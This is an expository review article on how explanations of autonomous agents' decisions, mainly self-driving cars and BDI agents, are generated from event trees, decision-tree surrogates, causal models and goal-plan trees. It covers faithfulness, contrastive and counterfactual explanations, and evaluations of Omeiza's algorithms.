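# Causal and non-causal explanations of autonomous agents' decisions, generated from trees of events

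## Events, trees and the two kinds of explanation

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that observes its surroundings, chooses an action and carries it out without a person directing each step. Self-driving cars and service robots are the usual examples. Many such agents can record what they observed, which rules or goals applied and what they did, and a program can then use these records to answer questions about a decision. Some answers name a cause of the decision, while others only describe what the agent is doing.

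A self-driving car has stopped at a junction. The light is red, and the car ahead has stopped too. A passenger might ask four questions about this.

| Question | A possible answer | Kind of explanation |
|---|---|---|
| What are you doing? | We are stopping at the junction. | Non-causal |
| Why? | We are stopping because the light is red. | Causal |
| Why didn't you go? | We didn't go because the light is red and the car ahead is stationary. | Causal, contrastive |
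| What if the light had been green? | We would still have stopped, because the car ahead is stationary. | Causal, counterfactual |

A causal explanation gives a reason for the action by naming what brought it about. A non-causal explanation, in the narrow sense, describes the agent's state or action without giving a reason. A contrastive explanation answers "why this and not that?", and a counterfactual explanation states what would have happened if things had been different, or what would have had to be different for the outcome to change. Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021) make the same distinction in *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, classing answers to "why", "why not" and "what if" as causal and answers to "what" as non-causal.

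The distinction between causal and non-causal explanations is less clear than it appears in the table. Omeiza's doctoral thesis, *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (2022), gives this example of a non-causal explanation: "We stopped to avoid a collision with the green vehicle." Most people would take that sentence as giving a reason, because it states a purpose. It is disputed whether explanations that cite a purpose or a rule count as causal.

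"What if" also covers two questions. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026) sorts a robot's questions by the rungs of Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie's "ladder of causation": seeing, doing and imagining. "What if I do this?" belongs to doing, since it calls for a prediction. "What if I had acted differently?" belongs to imagining, since answering it means keeping the actual moment fixed except for one change and working out the rest.

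### What a tree adds to a record

All these answers are built from a list of events. Each event is a timestamped observation, decision, action or outcome. At the junction, the list might record that the car approaches, the camera detects a red light, the radar detects a stationary car, the planning software chooses to brake, and the car stops. In Omeiza's design for an explainable car, the perception, planning and control systems all send data to a program that composes explanations and to an event data recorder, similar to an aircraft's flight recorder. An accident investigator can request all the explanations from a given period at once, while a passenger asks one question at a time.

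A list of events in time order doesn't record which event led to which. Foldvik (2026), in *Causal-Temporal Event Graphs*, shows this for software agents that call on other agents. Foldvik arranges the events as a tree with one root, in which every other event has exactly one parent (the event that caused it) and times strictly increase along each branch. In the junction example, one tree could place the decision to brake under the red light, and another could place it under the stationary car. Both trees give the same list, so nobody can recover the right tree from the list alone. Foldvik concludes that agents should store the causal links as they run.

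A branch of such a tree is also easy to read aloud from root to tip, as in "the camera detected a red light, so the software chose to brake, so the car stopped." But each event can have only one parent, so the braking can be placed under the red light or under the car ahead, not under both. Foldvik also distinguishes a well-formed tree from a correct one, because the format keeps whatever parent the agent's designers assigned, even if it is wrong.

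Trees can also represent alternatives. In *Learning to reason about and to act on physical cascading events* (2022), an "event tree" is a tree of possible futures, in which each node represents a sequence of events so far and its children represent the events that could come next. The full tree grows exponentially with its depth, so expanding all of it takes a lot of computation. *Algorithms for Causal Reasoning in Probability Trees* (Ortega, 2020) gives procedures for computing interventions and counterfactuals on trees of this general kind. Answering the question about the green light requires a branch where the light is green and the car ahead may or may not have moved, which a record of what happened does not contain.

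### Three things that share the name

So far "tree" has meant a tree of events. Omeiza's observation-rule-action tree is similar. A program builds it for one scene from what the car observed, the rules that applied and what the car did. Researchers also use "tree" for two other structures, and confusing the structures can change the answer a passenger gets.

A behaviour tree is the agent's own control program. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) describes how it runs. A signal called the "tick" enters at the root at regular intervals and passes down through the nodes from left to right. Each node that receives the tick returns success, failure or "running". A sequence node succeeds only if all its children succeed, while a fallback node tries its children in turn until one succeeds. A simple program for the junction would be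 a fallback with two options. The preferred option is a sequence that checks that the light is green, checks that the road ahead is clear, and then drives on. The other option is to stop. When the light is red, the first check fails, so the sequence fails and the fallback moves on to stopping. The check on the road ahead never runs, so the stationary vehicle did not affect this car's decision, although it would have made the car stop a moment later if the light had been green.

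A decision tree, by contrast, is a model that a learning algorithm builds from data by repeatedly splitting past cases according to their features. It predicts by testing one feature after another from root to leaf, and the tests along the way form the decision path, which is easy to translate into a sentence. Sometimes the decision tree is itself the model that makes the prediction. In other cases, researchers train one as a surrogate model, which imitates an agent too opaque to explain directly, and then explain the surrogate. Suppose that in the training data nearly every stop at a red light was behind a queue. The algorithm might then produce a tree that tests for a stationary car ahead and never tests the light. Its decision path would give the stationary car as the reason for stopping, which is false of the behaviour tree just described. Love and colleagues warn that, without an explicit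 causal model, an explanation based on a surrogate may credit a variable that is only correlated with the true cause.

### Causes as equations

A structural causal model supplies what the surrogate lacks. It is a set of variables with equations that state how each depends on others, so that one can change a variable and compute the effect. For the junction, let R be 1 if the light is red, C be 1 if the car ahead is stationary, and S be 1 if the self-driving car stops. Then

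S = R ∨ C

where ∨ means "or". The basic operation on such a model is an intervention, which researchers write as do(R = 0): force R to 0 regardless of what would normally determine it, then recompute everything downstream. Here do(R = 0) gives S = 0 ∨ 1 = 1, so the car still stops. Removing the stationary car with do(C = 0) gives S = 1 ∨ 0 = 1, and the car still stops. Only changing both sets it moving. If a cause is something without which the effect would not have occurred, then neither the red light nor the stationary car caused the stop, which is hard to believe. Formal definitions of an actual cause, meaning an event that caused a particular outcome on a particular occasion, try to handle such cases.

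The result also depends on what the model contains. The driver ahead probably stopped for the same light. In that case the model needs a second equation, C = R, so do(R = 0) also sets C to 0, and S becomes 0. If the light had been green, both cars would have driven on. The answer in the table, that the car would still have stopped, holds only if the car ahead had another reason to stand still, such as a breakdown.

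Three more terms describe how far people can rely on an explanation. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what determined the agent's decision. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) treats it as a requirement for most uses of explanations, especially when someone takes the explanation as evidence of why a model behaved as it did. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses that faithfulness differs from plausibility, because a fluent and persuasive explanation can miss the computation that produced the output. For example, "We stopped because the car ahead is stationary" would persuade any passenger looking through the windscreen, but it would be unfaithful for a car running the behaviour tree above.

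Soundness and completeness are guarantees about a method for finding causes, and both depend on a definition of "cause" chosen beforehand. A method is sound if everything it lists as a cause meets that definition, and complete if it leaves out nothing required. Neither guarantee implies the other, because a method that always returned an empty list would be sound, and one that listed every recorded event would be complete. *Searching for Actual Causes* (2025) therefore proves them separately. Neither ensures faithfulness, because a sound method applied to equations that do not match the agent's program will produce causes that are correct for the equations but wrong for the agent.

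An explanation can also become incomplete at three stages. The record may lack the stationary car because the radar missed it. The search may stop once it finds the red light. The spoken answer may also leave out a cause that the search found, often deliberately.

### Who asks, and what they want to hear

Passengers mostly want to know why the ride is not going as they expected. In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026), a language model decides whether an autonomous taxi should volunteer an explanation. The model receives the passenger's latest request, the current manoeuvre and a summary of the surroundings, including the distance to the vehicle ahead and the colour of the next traffic light. It is instructed to explain only if the manoeuvre clearly conflicts with the request, or delays it, for a safety reason, and to consider the most critical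 reason if there are several. A passenger who had asked the taxi to hurry would therefore get an explanation, probably a short one, if it stopped at a junction for safety.

*Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that nobody can fully verify a car controlled by a neural network before it goes on the road, so some failures will need explaining afterwards. Developers need to reproduce a failure and then prevent it, and these two tasks call for different explanations. A set of conditions sufficient to produce a failure is a poor guide to avoiding it, since the failure may still occur without those conditions (*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, 2026). In the junction example, the red light is enough to make the car stop, but removing it may not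 get the car moving.

Accident investigators arrive after the event and may have only the vehicle's explanation to go on. In the International Telecommunication Union's "Molly problem", for example, an unoccupied self-driving vehicle hits a girl who is crossing the road alone, and there are no eyewitnesses. Omeiza and colleagues argue that an account of what the vehicle observed and which rules and signs it acted on would give clues to the cause. A short explanation is not enough for this purpose. Omeiza concedes that explanations built from high-level descriptions of the scene serve passengers, but that an investigator must also examine how the perception system works.

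The best-known account of what ordinary people want from an explanation is Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which surveys more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller argues that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event. They use a contrast to select one or two causes from a possibly endless number. Someone who asks why P happened usually means why P happened rather than Q, where P is the "fact" and Q, which did not happen, is the "foil".

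The right explanation of a decision depends on the foil, the alternative outcome with which the decision is contrasted. If someone asks why a car stopped rather than pulling out around the one in front, the answer is that the light is red. If they ask why it stopped where it did rather than up at the line, the answer is that another car is in the way. The red light doesn't answer the second question because it would explain stopping in either place. Miller distinguishes the foil, which is a different outcome (the car drives on), from the counterfactual used in testing for causes, which is a different cause (the light is green). *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) generates an explanation by supposing that the foil had come true, working out what would have gone wrong, and giving that as the reason. For example, a vehicle took road A because the other route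 would have taken longer.

Miller therefore holds that displaying a causal chain is not yet an explanation, at least for a lay user, so reading out an entire branch of an event tree would fall short. However, people often leave the foil unspoken, and software has to guess it. Van Bouwel and Weber, two philosophers whom Miller cites, deny that every plain "why" question has an implicit foil. They think some questions come from curiosity and call for an unbroken causal chain. Much of the evidence concerns people explaining things to one another, so applying it to machines rests partly on argument. Miller also allows that where the aim is to win trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation might sometimes be better. That may suit a designer who wants to keep passengers calm, but it plainly conflicts with faithfulness.

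### An early attempt

Work on generating causal explanations from a store of events goes back at least to *Generating Decision Structures and Causal Explanations for Decision Making* (Star, 1988), a conference paper whose online copy is dated 2013. Star defined events as an agent's decisions together with their outcomes, and asked how a robot could use one database of facts and rules to produce both a plan and an explanation of what went wrong. Blind search is infeasible because five events that may or may not occur give 2⁵ = 32 possible states of the world, and 2³² (more than four billion) candidate rules for getting from one state to the next. Star therefore added knowledge about which events can cause which.

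The test case was a breakfast cereal that flopped although the firm had expected it to sell. Star's program built one structure for the planned success and another for the failure, then compared them to find the difference, which was shelf space. The cereal had ten inches, whereas earlier launches had four feet. This is a contrastive explanation, with the planned success as the foil. The comparison worked only after the program had replaced exact figures with coarse values, because at full detail almost every number differed between the two structures. The program also had to hold background conditions such as the tax rate fixed. Adding causal knowledge steadily reduced the number of operations, but the example was so simple that the program always found an answer anyway, and Star described the results as very preliminary.

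Researchers still disagree about where an agent's explanations should come from. Some think a tree of observations, rules and actions is enough, while others draw on the agent's own goals and plans. Love and colleagues are among those who accept something as a cause only after testing it against what would otherwise have happened, and other researchers defend explanations that name no cause. The disagreements are about whether causal answers help people more than plain descriptions do, whether the cause in the answer was the real one, how complete the record and the answer must be, and how to explain a decision made under uncertainty.

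## The view that a tree of observations, rules and actions is enough

An explanation of a driving decision may need only what the car observed, which road rule applied and what the car did. Omeiza, Webb and colleagues proposed explaining self-driving cars this way in *Towards Accountability* in 2021, and Omeiza then turned the proposal into algorithms and tested them in a thesis. The approach is attractive mainly because people can audit the explanations and passengers can understand them without training.

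Auditing a decision means comparing it with a standard. In *2.8 Explainability*, a guidance page for the car industry, Omeiza and Kunze describe accountability as the ability to determine whether a system's decision met the relevant standards, and to hold someone responsible if it did not. A tree that puts the road rule next to the observation includes the standard, which a log of sensor readings lacks. An auditor can then check separately whether the light was red, whether the law requires a stop at a red light, and whether the car stopped. Omeiza and Kunze also cite advice from Britain's National Physical Laboratory that investigators should be able to interrogate a car's decision-making system after an incident.

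The usual way to explain the decisions of a car run by a neural network is with a heatmap, an image that highlights the pixels that most influenced the network's output. Omeiza doubts that a passenger would learn anything clear from a heatmap, and points to evidence that some heatmap methods produce spurious highlights. Traffic lights, lanes and road rules already have names, so a program can turn them into a sentence with little more than a template.

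Human drivers seem to explain themselves in similar terms. In *From Spoken Thoughts to Automated Driving Commentary*, Omeiza, Anjomshoae and colleagues (2022) asked an advanced driving instructor to think aloud while driving through London, then analysed three hours of video containing 87 stops and 60 lane changes. The instructor usually began with an observation, saying what kind of road user he saw, what it was doing and where. He then gave his plan, sometimes with the rule behind it, followed by general remarks. When there was a lot to see, he picked out what was most relevant. He also made counterfactual comments, such as what would have happened if he had tried to go around a bus. The study covers only one driver, and the researchers concede that experts can find it difficult to explain their own actions, but it suggests that observation, rule and action are natural units for a spoken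 explanation.

### From scene graph to sentence

The observations come from a scene graph, which has a node for each object in the scene and an edge for each relation between two objects. *Towards Trustworthy Automated Driving through Qualitative Scene Understanding and Explanations* (Belmecheri, Gotlieb and colleagues, 2024) describes how a program can build one. For each frame of video, the program detects the objects, draws a box around each one and labels every pair with coarse relations, such as whether the two are close or far apart and whether one is approaching the other. At the junction, the label between the self-driving car and the car ahead might change from "far, approaching" to "close, static" over a few seconds. The labels are easy to put into words because they leave out exact measurements.

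Omeiza reduces each observation to a triple, O = ⟨C, X, P⟩, where C is the class of object, X is its action or state and P is its position relative to the self-driving car. The red light becomes ⟨traffic light, red, own lane⟩, and the car ahead becomes ⟨car, stopped, own lane⟩. The actions (A) are manoeuvres such as stopping or changing lane, and the rules (R) are the traffic constraints that the planning software must follow.

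An explanation is then a tuple, an ordered list whose length can vary. The tuple ⟨A, O, R⟩ gives a sentence of the form "The car [action] because [observation] and [rule]". A program fills the slots by moving through the tree and collecting a value for each. Different routes, called traversals, give different values, so the resulting explanations answer different questions.

For the junction, the tree could look like this:

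```
Scene: the car reaches the junction
├─ Observation: traffic light, red, own lane
│   └─ Rule: stop at a red light
│       ├─ Action: stop → rule kept
│       └─ Action: go   → runs the red light
└─ Observation: car, stopped, own lane
    └─ Rule: keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead
        ├─ Action: stop → rule kept
        └─ Action: go   → hits the car ahead
```

Each path ends in an outcome, including the paths for the action that the car didn't take. Omeiza and Kunze worked out such outcomes by hand for a left turn, to show who would be accountable on each path. The first branch of the junction tree gives these answers:

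| Question | Values collected | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What are you doing? | Action | We are stopping. |
| Why? | Action, observation, rule | We are stopping because the light in our lane is red and cars must stop at a red light. |
| Why didn't you go? | Rejected action, rule, observation | We can't go because cars must stop at a red light, and the light is red. |
| What if you went? | Rejected action, outcome | If we go, we will run a red light. |

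The wording follows templates that Omeiza wrote for a study with 101 participants. The non-causal answer, "We are stopping", uses the same branch as the causal one but leaves most of it out. One tree can therefore give a passenger a brief update and an auditor the rule.

Unlike Foldvik's event tree, which allows each event only one parent, this tree has "stop" on both branches. A program can report either reason or both, but the tree doesn't record which one made the car stop. The behaviour tree in the previous section never checked the road ahead after detecting the red light. An observation-rule-action tree for that car would still contain the second branch, because there was a stationary car ahead and the rule about safe distances did apply. The tree shows which reasons were good ones for stopping, which may be enough for an auditor who only wants to know whether the car broke a rule,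 but not for someone who wants to know what produced the decision.

### A second tree, which predicts the action

Omeiza's thesis sets out four explanation algorithms. All of them use a different kind of tree, either a decision tree or a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees that vote on the prediction. Omeiza trains the model on many recorded scenes to predict the driver's action from the observations. Each tree's internal nodes test features of the scene, and its leaves are actions.

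Switching to a decision tree loses the road rules, because the tree contains only regularities that the learning algorithm found in the data. The algorithm may learn that cars stop when the light is not green, but the tree has no node for the law that requires this, so the auditor cannot do the second check. The switch does add alternatives, because the tree is learned from many scenes and has branches for situations that did not occur this time.

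Here is a small decision tree for the junction:

```
1. Is the light green?
├─ no → 2. Is the stop line less than 40 m away?
│        ├─ no  → MOVE
│        └─ yes → 3. Is the stop line less than 15 m away?
│                 ├─ no  → SLOW DOWN
│                 └─ yes → STOP
└─ yes → 4. Is the car ahead stationary?
         ├─ no  → MOVE
         └─ yes → STOP
```

Suppose the light is red, the stop line is 10 metres away and the car ahead is stationary. The tree predicts STOP.

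### How the factual algorithm answers "why"

The factual algorithm reads from a single tree. With a random forest, it first keeps the trees that voted for the predicted action, collects their decision paths and picks the tree containing the most features that recur across those paths. An earlier version, published in *Assessing and Explaining Collision Risk in Dynamic Environments for Autonomous Driving Safety* (Nahata, Omeiza and colleagues, 2021), breaks ties by taking the tree with the most confident prediction. If the forest predicts a number, the algorithm uses the tree whose output is closest to the median. The junction example has only one tree, so it doesn't require this selection step.

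The algorithm then takes the decision path, which in the example is "light not green", "less than 40 m" and "less than 15 m".

Next, it merges inequalities, because a path can test the same feature several times and only the tightest limits matter. Anything less than 15 metres away is also less than 40 metres away, so the two remaining conditions are that the light is not green and that the stop line is less than 15 metres away. Omeiza calls these merged conditions "causes".

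The last step before producing a sentence is to select among the causes. The algorithm gives each feature an importance score, finds the cause with the highest score and adds any other whose score is less than 50% below it. The scores come from a method called Tree SHAP, which measures how much the model's output changes when a feature is added to various sets of other features, and averages the changes:

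φᵢ = (1/N) Σ [M(S ∪ {i}) − M(S)] / C(N − 1, |S|)

Here φᵢ is the score of feature i, and N is the number of features. The sum runs over every set S of the other features, and C(N − 1, |S|) is the number of those sets that are the same size as S. M(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known. A simple way to compute M(S) is to give the remaining features baseline values.

The baseline is a car at the same distance from the line, with a green light and a clear road. The output is 1 for STOP and 0 for anything else. The distance is the same in both cases, so its score is 0, and only the red light and the stationary car still need scores. Adding the red light to the baseline changes the output from 0 to 1. Adding it when the stationary car is already there changes nothing, because the output is already 1. The red light's score is the average of these two changes, ½ × (1 + 0)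 = ½, and the same calculation gives the stationary car a score of ½.

The distance falls below the threshold, so the algorithm drops it and keeps the light. A function that maps conditions to English phrases then produces "The light is not green, so the car stops." The improved version of the algorithm also attaches an entropy score to measure confidence.

The stationary car is missing from this answer, although its score equals the light's, because the algorithm selects only from conditions on the decision path and this path doesn't test the car ahead. Another tree could test the car ahead first and the light second. Within 15 metres of the line it would make the same predictions, but here the algorithm would give the stationary car as the cause. The cause the passenger hears would therefore depend on the order of the tests.

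### How the counterfactual algorithm answers "what if"

The counterfactual algorithm looks for what would have to be different for the model to predict another action. The user can name that action. Omeiza implements "why not" as a simple case of "what if", with the foil as the target. If the user names no action, the algorithm takes the nearest leaf with a different outcome. For the STOP leaf under node 3, this is the SLOW DOWN leaf on the same node's other branch.

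The algorithm then finds the lowest common ancestor of the two leaves, which is the last node their paths share. Here that is node 3, where the condition was "less than 15 m", so the algorithm negates it to get "at least 15 m". It also adds the conditions from any further tests on the path to the new leaf, but in this case there are none. The resulting explanation is true of the model but not much use to a passenger: "For the car to slow down instead of stopping, the stop line would have to be at least 15 metres away."

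Users can therefore specify features that the algorithm must not change. If the distance is fixed, the algorithm can't use the leaves on the other sides of nodes 3 and 2, because reaching either would change the distance. It moves up to node 1, which becomes the lowest common ancestor, and goes down the other side to the MOVE leaf under node 4. Negating node 1's condition gives "the light is green", and the rest of the path adds "the car ahead is not stationary". The answer becomes "For the car to move, the light would have to be green and the car ahead would have to be moving."

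This agrees with the equation S = R ∨ C from the previous section, where the car drives on only if both conditions change. It also includes the stationary car, which was missing from the factual answer.

One of the published examples has almost the same setting. A car in London stops behind a stationary vehicle at a red light. The factual explanation reads, "Traffic light is not green on ego's lane, so ego stops" ("ego" is the car whose action the researchers are explaining). The counterfactual explanation requires both a green light and a free lane. Omeiza and colleagues count the single cause in the factual answer as a success, because they wanted the algorithm to select among competing causes, as the driving instructor did. The answer is short and natural, but a passenger who heard only that answer might expect the car to set off as soon as the light changed. The counterfactual answer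 shows that the model would not predict this.

A decision tree can also answer the introduction's question, "What if the light had been green?", by changing the light in the record and running the record through the tree again. The answer at node 1 is now yes, but the car ahead is still stationary at node 4, so the prediction is still STOP. The tree has no equation linking the car ahead to the light, so this prediction assumes that the car had some other reason to stand still.

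### The test on collision risk

Nahata and colleagues tested the early version of both algorithms on data from Lyft, whose self-driving vehicles had recorded 1,118 hours of driving. They used the first 300 scenes, each about 25 seconds long, to predict the risk of a collision one, three and five seconds ahead. The features included speeds, distances, estimated times to collision and fourteen "loom rates", which indicate how quickly another road user is filling the car's field of view. A road user counted as high risk if it would be less than 10 metres away at the chosen time.

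The random forest classified the risk well, with an F1 score (which combines false alarms and missed cases on a scale from 0 to 1) of 0.90 at one second and 0.82 at five. Single decision trees classified it nearly as well but were much worse at predicting a numerical risk score. At one second, the forest explained 92% of the variation in that score, and a single tree explained only 51%. This matters for the explanations because the forest's accuracy comes from combining many trees, while the factual algorithm reads out the path of just one.

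In one example, the forest gave another vehicle a risk score of 0.49. The counterfactual explanation listed two conditions for a score below 0.3. A loom rate called "alpha6" had to be above zero, and the other vehicle's speed had to be above 6.79 metres per second. When Nahata and colleagues set the speed to 7, the predicted risk fell to 0.26, so the explanation was right about the model, at least in this case. They mention no change to the loom rate, so the first condition may have been unnecessary.

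They also compared their factual explanations with the features Tree SHAP ranked highest and found similar features in both. The check was informal, and two methods can agree about a model even if it is wrong about what happens on the road.

The sentences are also hard to read. One of them explains a high-risk classification with limits on six variables, including "alpha1", "alpha5", "alpha7" and "beta1". Omeiza concedes that such text is for engineers. The thesis lists three other limitations of the early algorithms, which reported every condition on the path, could not keep features fixed and gave no measure of confidence. The later versions were meant to fix all of these.

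### The test in London

For the later versions, Omeiza needed data whose features were already named. The result was the SAX ("Sense-Assess-eXplain") dataset, which contains 9.5 hours of driving in London with the instructor's spoken commentary. Annotators with driving knowledge drew 35,729 boxes around objects in the video and labelled each object's class, action and position. They also marked whether each object had influenced the instructor's action and whether he had mentioned it.

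Omeiza sampled 2,755 single-frame records from this material: 800 stops, 900 straight moves, 483 right lane changes and 572 left lane changes. Each frame is described by five features: the traffic light, the car's plan, and the most important road user in each of three lanes (the car's own lane, the adjacent oncoming lane and the adjacent lane going the same way).

Two of these choices affect how much the test can show. Where a lane held several road users, Omeiza kept only the one with the most influence on the driver's decision, judged by size and proximity, which ruled out some possible causes before the algorithm ran. The "plan" was the action recorded a certain number of frames later. An autonomous car's planning software could supply a real plan, but in this dataset the explanation may refer to an action the driver had not yet decided on.

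The random forest predicted the right action in 75% of test cases. Always guessing "move" would have scored about 35%, so the model had learned a good deal. But Omeiza drew the training and test frames at random, and they came from clips of only two to four seconds. If nearly identical frames from one clip ended up in both sets, the model would probably do worse on new scenes. Even at 75%, the model gets one action in four wrong, and the algorithm then explains an action the car didn't take.

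In one of the published examples, the car was changing to the right-hand lane, but the model predicted that it was moving straight ahead. The explanation read, "Traffic light is green on ego's lane, so ego moves straight." A passenger would notice the mistake at once, but an auditor reading a log of explanations months later might miss it unless the log also contained the car's actual movements.

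In another example, the program gave a faulty explanation of a left lane change, citing the plan to move right as the reason for moving left. The car soon had to move back to the right because the left lane ran into roadside buildings. The dataset did not cover buildings or other static objects, so no explanation could mention them.

Omeiza also asked 20 people with British driving licences to judge the explanations. They watched 12 four-second clips, three for each action, and rated the factual and counterfactual explanations from 0 (completely wrong) to 3 (correct). With 20 judges and three clips, each type of explanation could receive at most 60 ratings of "correct" per action. The highest and lowest results were:

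| Explanation | "Correct" ratings out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Factual, stop (highest factual) | 42 |
| Counterfactual, stop (highest counterfactual) | 39 |
| Counterfactual, move (lowest counterfactual) | 20 |
| Factual, right lane change (lowest factual) | 7 |

The explanations of stops were fairly good, but the judges usually found errors in the factual explanations of right lane changes. Omeiza blames the small number of lane changes in the dataset. This is plausible, since the model also predicted stops and moves more accurately than lane changes, and more data might well help. But three clips per action is a very small sample, and the judges could only compare each sentence with what they saw on the screen. A high rating means that an experienced driver found the explanation believable, but the driver could not tell which observation had determined the action.

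### The objection to surrogates

Omeiza and colleagues explicitly define a cause as a split condition for a feature at a node. But a feature can separate the training cases well without having influenced anyone's decision, like the stationary car in the earlier queue example.

The London model was also a surrogate. It learned to imitate the instructor's decisions, and no autonomous car took part in that test. Omeiza's thesis acknowledges the problem and calls the results "approximate explanations" because nobody can guarantee that they are faithful. In the collision-risk test, however, the algorithms explained the tree-based models' own predictions.

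Omeiza replies that an explainer that has learned the rules and principles of driving from a human should also work for an autonomous car, because human and automated drivers have to follow the same ones and developers often train self-driving cars on recordings of human drivers. Omeiza also assumes a car with separate perception, planning and control systems, which give the surrogate much richer information than a single opaque network would.

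The reply works for questions about justification. If a passenger wants to know whether there was a good reason to stop, "the light is red" is a good answer no matter who or what was driving. It works less well for questions about causes, because two drivers can act in line with the same rule but stop for different reasons. Suppose a faulty radar reports an obstacle that isn't there, and the car brakes just as the light turns red. The surrogate's explanation would be the red light, as it would be for a human driver, and the fault would go unnoticed. Training the surrogate on the autonomous car's own records would remove the mismatch between human and machine, but the surrogate could still only infer the car's reasons from its behaviour.

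Later work on scene graphs makes the difficulty look more serious. Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon in the Streets*, trained 100 models on the same driving scenes, changing only the random choices made during training. Each model was a gradient-boosted ensemble, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. All 100 performed within 2% of one another. The researchers then ranked the features each model relied on when explaining an action, and the rankings differed significantly. They suggest that this ambiguity is inherent in the problem and not just a result of how they built the models. If they are right, a more accurate surrogate would not be enough to determine which cause to report, because many equally accurate surrogates would point to different causes.

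Belmecheri and colleagues, whose scene graphs Spieker's group used, claim less for their explanations. Their method scores each object by how well its recent movements fit the action. In their example, a vehicle stops near two other objects, which score 0.8 and 0.2, so the program gives the first as the explanation. They call this a post-hoc rationalization because it justifies why the vehicle might have chosen the action without any knowledge of what went on inside the vehicle. That term seems to fit the London explanations too, and it is more accurate than "cause".

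A tree can also control the car directly, which removes the need for a surrogate. Paleja, Niu and colleagues developed a way to train tree-shaped controllers directly through reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. They argue that autonomous driving needs control policies that people can interpret and verify. The tests on such a controller's decision path produce the action, so reading them out would be faithful to the controller. The passenger would find the sentences easy to understand only if the tests were about things like traffic lights and lanes, rather than raw measurements similar to Nahata's loom rates.

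## The view that explanations should come from the agent's own goals and plans

Some agents choose their actions by working through a tree of goals and plans. A program can explain such an agent's decision by reading the reasons from that tree, without a surrogate model. If a car has one plan for stopping at red lights and another for stopping in queues, and it ran the plan for red lights, then the red light was its reason for stopping.

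Most of these agents follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. A survey, *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025), defines beliefs as the agent's information about the world, which may be incomplete or wrong. Desires are the states the agent aims to bring about, and intentions are what it has decided to pursue actively. All three are data that a programmer can inspect, despite their psychological names. At the junction, the car's beliefs would include "the light is red", its desires would include reaching the passenger's destination, and its current intention might be to wait at the line. In most BDI systems, programmers write the plans in advance and the agent selects from them as it runs.

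Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, in *Why Bad Coffee?*, also argue for the approach on psychological grounds. They draw on Bertram Malle, who found that people explain their actions by citing beliefs, desires and "valuings", which are positive or negative attitudes towards an action or its outcome. People should therefore find software's explanations easy to follow if they use the same terms.

Unlike Omeiza's thesis, this approach can treat a purpose as a cause. If a belief-desire-intention (BDI) program controls a car, avoiding a collision could be a goal in the program, and the car might have stopped only because it was running a plan for that goal.

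### How a goal-plan tree works

A goal-plan tree sets out an agent's goals, the alternative plans for each goal and the actions in each plan. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents*, defines it with a short grammar:

```
GT    ::= (ActionName, Pre, Post) | (GoalName, Type, Child+)
Child ::= (Cond, GT)
Type  ::= all | seq | one | sone | xone
```

A tree (GT) is either a single action or a goal with one or more children, each of which is a tree in its own right. An action has a precondition (Pre), which must hold before the agent can perform it, and a postcondition (Post), which holds afterwards. The condition attached to a child (Cond) must hold before the agent can choose that child. The goal's type determines what the agent does with the children:

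| Type | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| all | Carries out every child, in any order |
| seq | Carries out every child, in a fixed order |
| one | Chooses one child whose condition holds |
| sone | Goes through the children in a fixed order and takes the first whose condition holds |
| xone | Takes the only child whose condition holds, since the conditions exclude one another |

In the coffee example of Winikoff and colleagues, Jo is an academic visiting another university who needs coffee. The machine in the kitchen is free but requires a staff card and makes bad coffee. Jo's colleague Ann has a machine in her office that makes good coffee from pods, also free. A shop a few buildings away sells very good coffee at a high price. The tree looks like this:

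```
Get coffee (one)
├─ Get kitchen coffee (seq)     if a staff card is available
│   ├─ Get a staff card (one)
│   │   ├─ Get own card         if Jo has a card
│   │   └─ Get colleague's card if a colleague is available
│   ├─ Go to the kitchen
│   └─ Get coffee from the machine
├─ Get office coffee (seq)      if Ann is in her office
│   ├─ Go to the office
│   ├─ Get a pod
│   └─ Get coffee from the machine
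└─ Get shop coffee (seq)        if Jo has money
    ├─ Go to the shop
    ├─ Pay
    └─ Get coffee
```

Winikoff and colleagues also label the three options with their quality, cost and distance, so that the agent can prefer some to others. They took the idea from *No Pizza for You*, in which Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues proposed that BDI agents select plans according to values.

### "Why did you go to the shop?"

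Suppose that a staff card is available, Jo has money and Ann is out. Jo goes to the shop, and someone asks why. The algorithm works down from the root of the tree and ignores any branch in which nothing happened before the action in question, because such a branch couldn't have influenced it. It collects five factors:

| Factor | Kind | Where the algorithm finds it |
|---|---|---|
| I had money. | Belief | The condition of the option Jo took |
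| Ann was not in her office. | Belief | The condition of an option that was unavailable |
| I preferred shop coffee to kitchen coffee. | Preference | An option that was available but that Jo didn't take |
| I wanted to get shop coffee. | Goal | The goal above the action |
| I needed to go to the shop in order to get coffee there. | Link | A later action that depends on this one |

The broader goal of getting coffee is missing because the algorithm skips goals at which the agent chooses between options. "I wanted to get shop coffee" already implies it.

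Another algorithm puts the factors into English and can explain the preference. If quality matters most, the answer is that the shop has the best coffee. If Jo had gone to the kitchen instead, the answer could be that the coffee there was cheaper and closer, although quality mattered most.

The method also covers failed attempts. Suppose Jo sets out for Ann's office, but Ann leaves for a meeting before Jo arrives. The plan fails, so the agent goes back up the tree to the last choice and takes another option, the shop. If asked why it chose the shop, the agent answers that it had money, preferred good coffee to bad, and had tried and failed to get pod coffee. A decision tree that tests only the current situation would omit the failed attempt unless its designers had included past failures as a feature.

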